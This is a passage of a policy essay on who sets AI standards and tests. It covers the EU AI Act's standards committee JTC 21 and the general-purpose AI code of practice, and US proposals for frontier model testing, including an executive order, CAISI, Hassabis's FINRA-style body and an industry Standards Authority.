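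Their remedy is local testing for particular uses, with public debate about what counts as a good result. This would give people like that tenant more say over the task. It would also make models harder to compare, because a housing office in one city and a hospital in another would run different tests. Each would still have to choose a harness and a scoring rule, and would probably have to hire technical experts to do it.

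## Who writes the standards and the code behind the EU AI Act?

A European committee is writing standards that most companies selling "high-risk" AI systems in the European Union will probably follow, because that is the easiest way to comply with the AI Act. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Astra, and a voluntary code of practice describes how their developers can comply.

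The Act leaves the committee a lot to decide. It requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk that is. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with questions such as how easily a toy may catch fire. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

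### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by asking one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations for a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on AI, and it amended the request in 2025. The two had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission left out the third organisation, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

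| Stage | What happens | What gives a participant an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | A company or person joins a national standards body, usually for a fee, and asks to take part | Money; branches in several countries |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's five working groups turn contributions into a draft | Paid staff time; an internal policy to offer as a starting point |
| National position | A "mirror committee" in each country agrees what its delegation will say | Seats on several mirror committees |
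| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment on the draft through a national body | Staff who can read it closely and propose exact wording |
| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the final draft | Support in many national committees |
| Citation | The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal | Much less, because the Commission decides alone |

Once the standard is cited, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

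A company that already has an internal policy has an advantage when a standard is drafted. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Suppose a working group needs a procedure for finding bias in training data, and a company submits the twelve steps it already uses. If the other members rewrite four of them, the company has to change only those four, while a competitor without a procedure has to introduce all twelve. The group may also have stopped asking whether the standard should require a list of steps at all.

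A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each and repeat its view there. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that some companies also pay consultants to speak for them in other countries. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries make very similar points, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

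Staff time may matter most. A national committee can have more than a hundred members on paper, but an officer active in one said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A source at a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. A large company can pay someone to be one of the five, or recruit an engineer who already has good connections in the committee.

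### How many committee members work for companies?

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others clearly described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

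More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The 55% figure is very uncertain because the search may have missed many committee members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the committee had 300 members, the search missed 157. The corporate share would then be 26% if none of them worked for companies or consultancies, and 78% if all of them did. With exactly 200 members, the range would be 39% to 68%.

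The extremes are unlikely, but the estimate is reliable only if the missing people resemble the ones the search found. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports their membership. But consultants may be more likely to report it, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients, while a civil servant gains little from mentioning it. In a committee of 300, companies and consultancies would have a majority if they supplied at least 73 of the missing 157 members.

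The result also depends on how one classifies consultants. Company employees alone made up 38% of the sample. Outsiders cannot tell whether a consultant speaks for a large technology company or is a freelancer with no such client.

This could explain why official statements seem to conflict. In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent members a questionnaire. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

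The Commission didn't define "independents" or give a response rate. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had 65 people outside companies and consultancies. If all 65 fell into the questionnaire's other categories, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent for those categories to exceed half. The Commission and Corporate Europe Observatory could therefore be describing much the same committee.

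Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which is firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the members of each committee in France, the Netherlands and Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee's members and two of the British committee's 89. These committees decide how their countries vote, so an industry majority there probably matters more than one among the experts in a working group.

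Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so Microsoft doesn't simply control three votes. But they also take part in the discussion that produces that position. One expert said a person can influence others by asking for clarification at the right moment, or by supporting a proposal without enthusiasm.

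The Commission considers a large industry presence reasonable because standards are highly technical and companies are their main users. This competence explanation is somewhat convincing, since someone who has never built a hiring system may write a requirement that no hiring system can meet. It is less convincing when a committee has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

### What unions and consumer groups can do

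European law gives four interests a right to take part in standard-setting through EU-funded organisations. Small Business Standards represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental interests and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. None of these organisations has a vote, whereas AIDS activists became voting members of the committees that oversaw drug research.

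The European Commission reports average annual operating grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, and says that EU funding offsets most of their spending on standards. The grants are for standards work on every subject they follow, from AI to machinery, so ETUC can't spend all of its €366,000 on JTC 21. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the AI meetings while gathering members' views is a full-time job.

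In January 2023, ETUC and Small Business Standards set up an inclusiveness task group in JTC 21, which an ETUC representative has chaired from the start. The group publishes an AI standards newsletter with around 500 subscribers, and it ran the membership questionnaire. It has also proposed ways to make the process more inclusive, but the proposals are on an online platform that requires a login.

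Small Business Standards has no vote, but it convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. This strengthens its position, because a convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. But small firms may want lighter requirements as much as large ones do, so a job applicant worried about discrimination can't assume that this convenor shares her interests.

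Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the working groups. Camille Dornier, a consumer advocate who had followed JTC 21, said participation was better than usual in AI, but that its impact would become clear only after the votes.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the Commission's oversight of JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

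Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In 2024 it confirmed that these standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how CEN and CENELEC produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the rulings.

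In February 2026 the European Commission replied that it did monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. But the Commission said the standards organisations should decide the technical content, as long as it matched the law.

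The Commission also said it couldn't supply the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. If that is right, even the officials who follow JTC 21 have no official record of how many people in a meeting share an employer.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission each gave an incomplete account of the confidentiality rules. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted a code of conduct that stops participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission quoted the full clause, which is much narrower than a general ban because it applies when participants use information missing from the official minutes, and lets them reveal names with consent. But one participant believed the rules prohibited discussing who was on the committee, and the minutes aren't public.

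The legal dispute is mainly about when a standard becomes law. The Commission argued that the 2024 ruling applies only after citation, so it creates no right to see drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory would presumably reply that the important choices are made before a standard is cited. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but the draft doesn't show which alternatives the working group rejected or who opposed them.

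The Commission also refused to hold the committee to the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest in the outcome, but not against disclosure, because a Microsoft engineer could disclose her employer and keep attending. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

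In a note attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had gone beyond what was customary for other standards, citing the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter. Nobody seems to dispute this. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, had also published a dashboard of the committee's projects in 2024, which he called highly unusual.

In her letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and had tried to include more groups. But she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more openness. On 27 November she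 asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. If the Commission does comply, minutes and records of comments would be more informative than a list of names. They could show that a company proposed a sentence, that a union objected, and what the group did next.

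### Why some participants win

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private rule-making in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), drawing partly on surveys of businesses in several countries. They argued that money and technical skill are necessary for influence but not sufficient. A participant also needs to learn about a proposal early, while it is still easy to change, and to have an effective way to get its view represented. Both depend on how well the institutions in its home country fit the international ones.

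In most European countries a single national body gathers opinions and represents the country at ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations. In the United States, many competing organisations set standards. Büthe and Mattli therefore expected European companies to do better at ISO and IEC than American ones, even when the Americans had more money and equally good engineers.

The prominence of Microsoft and IBM in JTC 21 is compatible with Büthe and Mattli's theory, because these companies enter through their European branches. They can therefore use the same national bodies as their European rivals, and more of them at once. The theory also explains why skilled people at a non-profit might achieve little if they receive the documents nine months late. However, Büthe and Mattli did their research long before JTC 21 existed, and they studied rivalry between businesses more than contests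 between companies and unions.

Participating early often means working on international standards before the European committee starts. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international standards that meet European requirements. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards. JTC 21's dashboard showed that more than a third of the AI standards under development closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those represented companies. The organisations representing unions and consumers in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the ISO/IEC meetings.

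### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

Membership lists don't show whose wording ended up in a standard. CEN and CENELEC don't share working documents outside the drafting process, so outsiders can't count how many of a company's comments the drafters accepted. The best-documented dispute over a standard's wording concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems.

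The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 for this. A Microsoft employee edited both 42001 and the corresponding European project. Companies that already followed 42001 would have had little to change.

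Other members objected that 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act concerns products. In 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost the company €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in fines and business if it doesn't. A company that considers only its own risk might not fix the tool. Under the Act, risk includes the harm to the applicants, even if that harm costs the company nothing.

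The companies lost the main argument. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable, citing fundamental differences over risk and the purpose of the management system. In October 2026 a separate European standard on quality management, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

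Companies had more people, an existing text and the editor's job, but they still couldn't get JTC 21 to accept 42001 as it stood. This is some of the strongest evidence that they can't simply write their own rules through the committee. Their opponents had a good argument and the support of the Commission, which could refuse to cite the resulting standard. It is therefore risky for a company to pursue a proposal that plainly conflicts with the Act, however many national committees support it.

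The Commission's power is weaker where the Act is vague. If the Act requires only that risk be "acceptable", an official can't easily show that a lenient standard contradicts it. Standards organisations also tend to specify procedures rather than results, which Hallensleben said makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every step for reducing bias and still sell a biased system. Companies may have more influence over these parts of the standards, and that influence would be harder to trace because they wouldn't have to overcome a clear legal objection.

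The rejection of 42001 also does not show how much of it the companies kept. A line-by-line comparison with EN 18286 would show how much of the international text JTC 21 reused, but not who asked for each change.

International standards may still enter European law by other routes. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the EU had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on data quality, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Adoption by the European standards bodies would give companies a presumption of compliance only if the Commission also cited the standard.

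### Who gained from the delay?

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but by that autumn most were badly late.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards. They let a standard go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. They also assigned a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

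Both measures probably helped people who were already deeply involved. A small drafting group excludes anyone who can attend only occasionally, and unions have few people to spare for regular meetings. The effect of skipping the last vote is harder to assess. Unions and consumer groups had no vote to lose, and industry is strong in the national committees that had one. But those committees also lost a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry, including changes that weakened a draft.

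EN 18286 came out of this faster process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives companies a presumption of compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The presumption does not extend to the Act's other requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

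Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply in August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law lists the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

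The delay gave companies that sell these systems more time, whether or not they caused it. They may have gained more than the extra months, because a system already on the market before the deadline is generally exempt from the new duties unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company could sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years by leaving it largely unchanged. Job applicants go without the protection for at least 16 months, and possibly for as long as an employer keeps using an old tool.

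Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the global level. The evidence for this is thin. Sincere disagreement about a difficult text could also explain a year of argument, and some companies wanted standards quickly so that they would know how to comply. The new deadlines don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies now have less to gain from stalling, unless they think they can win another postponement.

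On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up European standards in general, which would cut the average drafting time from around six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The proposal also aims to increase transparency, help small firms take part and make some standards free to read. It would allow more use of alternative technical specifications, which could strengthen the Commission's position if a committee is slow. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to it.

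### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU wanted guidance for general-purpose models sooner than a standards committee could provide it, so the Act called for a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts to chair it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, whereas companies often write it in standards committees.

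Developers had privileged access to the people writing the code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they could discuss the content with the chairs in dedicated workshops, without other interested groups present. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had asked to take part in the wider process, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. There are practical reasons to meet separately with the few companies that know how frontier models work and will have to follow the rules, but civil society groups can't respond to the companies' arguments if they don't hear them.

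Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that developers would do most of the work on the code. The code's successive drafts are a better test of this prediction than workshop attendance, and they were public, unlike JTC 21's working documents.

The rules on outside evaluation matter because developers have so much control over who tests their models. The code's first draft, in November 2024, called for independent expert testing of the riskiest models before release. The final code, published in July 2025, also requires qualified outside evaluators but allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and couldn't find any qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

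These exceptions give developers some of the flexibility they probably wanted, but there are also reasonable justifications for them. Repeating a full outside evaluation for a minor update could waste the time of the few organisations able to do one, and a rule that nobody can follow for lack of evaluators would not make models safer. Comparing the drafts shows that the final rule is more specific and allows exceptions, but not whether the chairs added the exceptions because developers asked for them in a workshop or because they foresaw the problem themselves.

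The second exception could also reward developers for helping to cause the shortage of evaluators it is meant to address. If developers give only a few evaluators early access to their models, fewer will be qualified the next time developers search for one. The exception's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly the AI Office checks a developer's claim that its search failed.

Companies also had influence over the code because they could refuse to sign it. A code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the chairs had a reason to keep it acceptable to developers. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

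Meta's refusal to sign shows that the developers' influence had limits, since even with privileged access they didn't get a text that all of them would accept. Meta is still bound by the Act. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

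## Who sets the tests for frontier models in the United States?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and no federal law requires a developer to let anyone test a frontier model before release. Yet in June 2026 the federal government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Federal officials, the largest developers and several states have since made competing proposals for who should test such models and who should choose the tests.

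### A classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government select together. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models.

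The NSA therefore controls both the test and the threshold, which developers usually set for themselves. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they don't rely on developers' money. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

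The government has also made the rest of the arrangement hard to judge. It finalised the voluntary framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not be a covered model.

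An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which barely meets the minimum of 20 working days that AEF-1 suggests for substantially novel systems.

### The freeze on Anthropic's models

The government soon showed that it could stop a release without a developer's cooperation. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after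 negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

These two cases suggest that compute and models do not decide everything, since the government had no frontier model of its own and still overrode the company that did. They also make "voluntary" reviews less voluntary in practice. The executive order created no licence, but it left agencies' existing powers in place, including export controls, and a developer that declines a review has to consider whether the government will use those powers instead.

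The government overrode Anthropic on the timing of the release, but it isn't clear that officials brought their own safety standard to the negotiation. The account of the negotiations doesn't mention a test result that would have settled when to allow the release. The Commerce Department also had to get GPT-5.6 from OpenAI to test it, and officials probably relied on both companies to explain what their models could do and how their safeguards worked.

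### A small federal centre

The obvious place for the government to build its own expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI would spend that much on compute in less than two hours at the rate its president forecast for 2026. If the centre spent its whole budget on running Astra on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, it could pay for about 270 runs and would have nothing left for staff.

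The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration hired one in April and dismissed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months without giving a reason, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Dismissing the first director avoided one possible conflict of interest, but probably also deprived the centre of useful knowledge.

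By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which is some evidence that developers don't always want weak testers. But after June a developer might have preferred a familiar testing centre to another export-control order.

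### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to do the testing. He told Axios that the government's treatment of Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". (He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).)

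In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis based the new body on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for first-rate technical staff and a lot of compute. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

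In his essay, Hassabis wrote that the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but Axios reported from its interview that he envisaged an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award in computer science. On a board of fifteen, three independent members would fit the essay's description, while a majority would take at least eight. The difference would matter most when members who worked for developers agreed with one another.

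The standards body would also decide which models are "Frontier-class" by setting and regularly updating thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep the questions private so that companies couldn't tailor their models to them. This order is practical because developers have most of the relevant experience, but it gives them the most influence while everyone is still deciding what the tests should measure.

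Hassabis expected companies to want the label, writing in the essay that being a "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige". A company might volunteer for testing partly for the status. But companies earn the label through their models' capabilities, not their safety. During the voluntary stage, a developer whose model did badly on every safety test would still be a Frontier Lab, and customers might mistake the label for an endorsement.

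Suppose the threshold is 80 points, and one company's model scores 81 while another's scores 79. Only the first company gets the title and a month of testing, though the second company's model is probably about as dangerous. The second company has a reason to train for the benchmark if the title attracts customers, and the first has a reason to make its model score a little lower if the testing costs more than the title is worth. Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies face those choices.

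The proposal quickly gained support. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, rival developers and European officials before he published it. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stricter option, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day.

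### The plan for a Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings about a standards body since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman wanted a federal framework, but thought the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without government support.

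By then the government's support was in doubt. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but it didn't win enough backing inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it took any further part.

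On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It was still a plan at the end of September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and that its enforcement powers had not yet been set out.

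Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex testing and wanted the authority to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

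The companies' candidates to lead the authority included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed White House science policy under President Biden. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies hadn't approached all of them. Barnes and Christiano have the expertise for the job, but their reputations could also make outsiders trust the authority before it had tested anything. If Barnes joined, METR would also have to consider the implications of its founder advising a body created by three of the companies METR evaluates.

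### Objections to a club of developers

Zuckerberg and Huang had doubts about new AI regulation in general. Huang also rejects the main reason for it, and said in September that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the authority's first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to their models later if they crossed a threshold. Meta could then have to meet requirements that three of its competitors had written.

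Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but said people disagreed about who should write them, who could take part and whose interests they would serve. Cohere competes with these companies, as it did when its researchers criticised Chatbot Arena, but a competitor is also well placed to notice a rule that would exclude it.

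Hassabis had partly anticipated this complaint. His proposal gives open-source developers a place on the board, exempts weaker models, and makes the Frontier Lab title available to anyone who meets the criteria. The exemption protects a small company only while it stays small, and Cohere presumably wants to grow. A place on the board would address the complaint better, if the developers who held it had enough votes and technical staff to question a proposed test. The three companies had not settled who could join the Standards Authority, so Gomez's question about participation remained unanswered.

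Other critics doubt that industry can police itself at all. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, who runs the non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the rules compulsory. Kahn thinks the proposal may be the most that the current administration will accept. That is a reasonable argument for starting with a weak body, so long as that body doesn't become an excuse for never creating a stronger one. According to 李, someone who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum raised a similar worry, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another organisation.

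### What FINRA has that the AI plans lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it, as developers would fund an AI body. But its authority comes from a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act, which requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

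| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Rarely, if it trades securities with the public | Yes at first; later, a frontier model would have to pass to enter the US market | Membership rules undecided |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC, under federal law | The federal government, through an agency he didn't name | No government body |
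| What can it do to a company that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspend or expel it, subject to appeal to the SEC and then the courts | Nothing specified at first; later, failing the test would keep a model off the market | Enforcement powers not set out |

The Standards Authority would therefore copy the part of FINRA that industry runs and pays for, without the law and the federal agency that make its rules binding. A broker that FINRA expels may have to close, but a developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models and would mainly damage its reputation.

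Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering an AI body under the SEC. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders. Both agencies' powers concern financial markets, and language models are not securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before either agency could require AI developers to join such a body.

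The number of members also matters. FINRA has thousands, and can fine or lose one without much damage to its budget. If three developers split the Standards Authority's costs equally, losing one would remove a third of its income. The authority might hesitate to fail a model from a developer that paid so much of its staff's salaries.

FINRA still has critics, despite its powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought qualified. The consultancy's clients may benefit from evidence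 that brokers misbehave, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labelled none if it meant to use the label.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the administration brought six companies into a weaker, voluntary accord. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists their four commitments. Each company will create internal controls over its models, give an internal team the power to implement them, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Meta and Nvidia signed. One possible reason is that the accord lets each company keep its own controls and pick its own auditor, while a common standards body would have given its competitors a say.

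The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approves of letting auditors work without a government licence, because licensing can be slow and rigid. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. This gives the accord some force, but vague promises would be hard to enforce. Suppose a company promises "robust" controls and installs a monitor that covers 60% of its AI agents. If the auditor it hired calls that robust, the commission would struggle to prove deception. The accord also doesn't specify when the government may intervene or which powers it may use, so a company could still face an overnight freeze like Anthropic's.

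Officials and the six companies met again in early December to set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before the company had finished writing the standards she was hired to check. She might be able to improve the standards, but the company would still make the final decision and could replace her.

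The auditor checks only whether the company has the controls it promised, which is also a narrower task than testing a model. A company with a dangerous model could pass such an audit if its controls matched its description of them.

### Who chooses the auditors under state law?

States have gone further than the federal government in putting duties into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind California's SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and her co-authors also think California will need to strengthen the system of outside assessment that these checks depend on.

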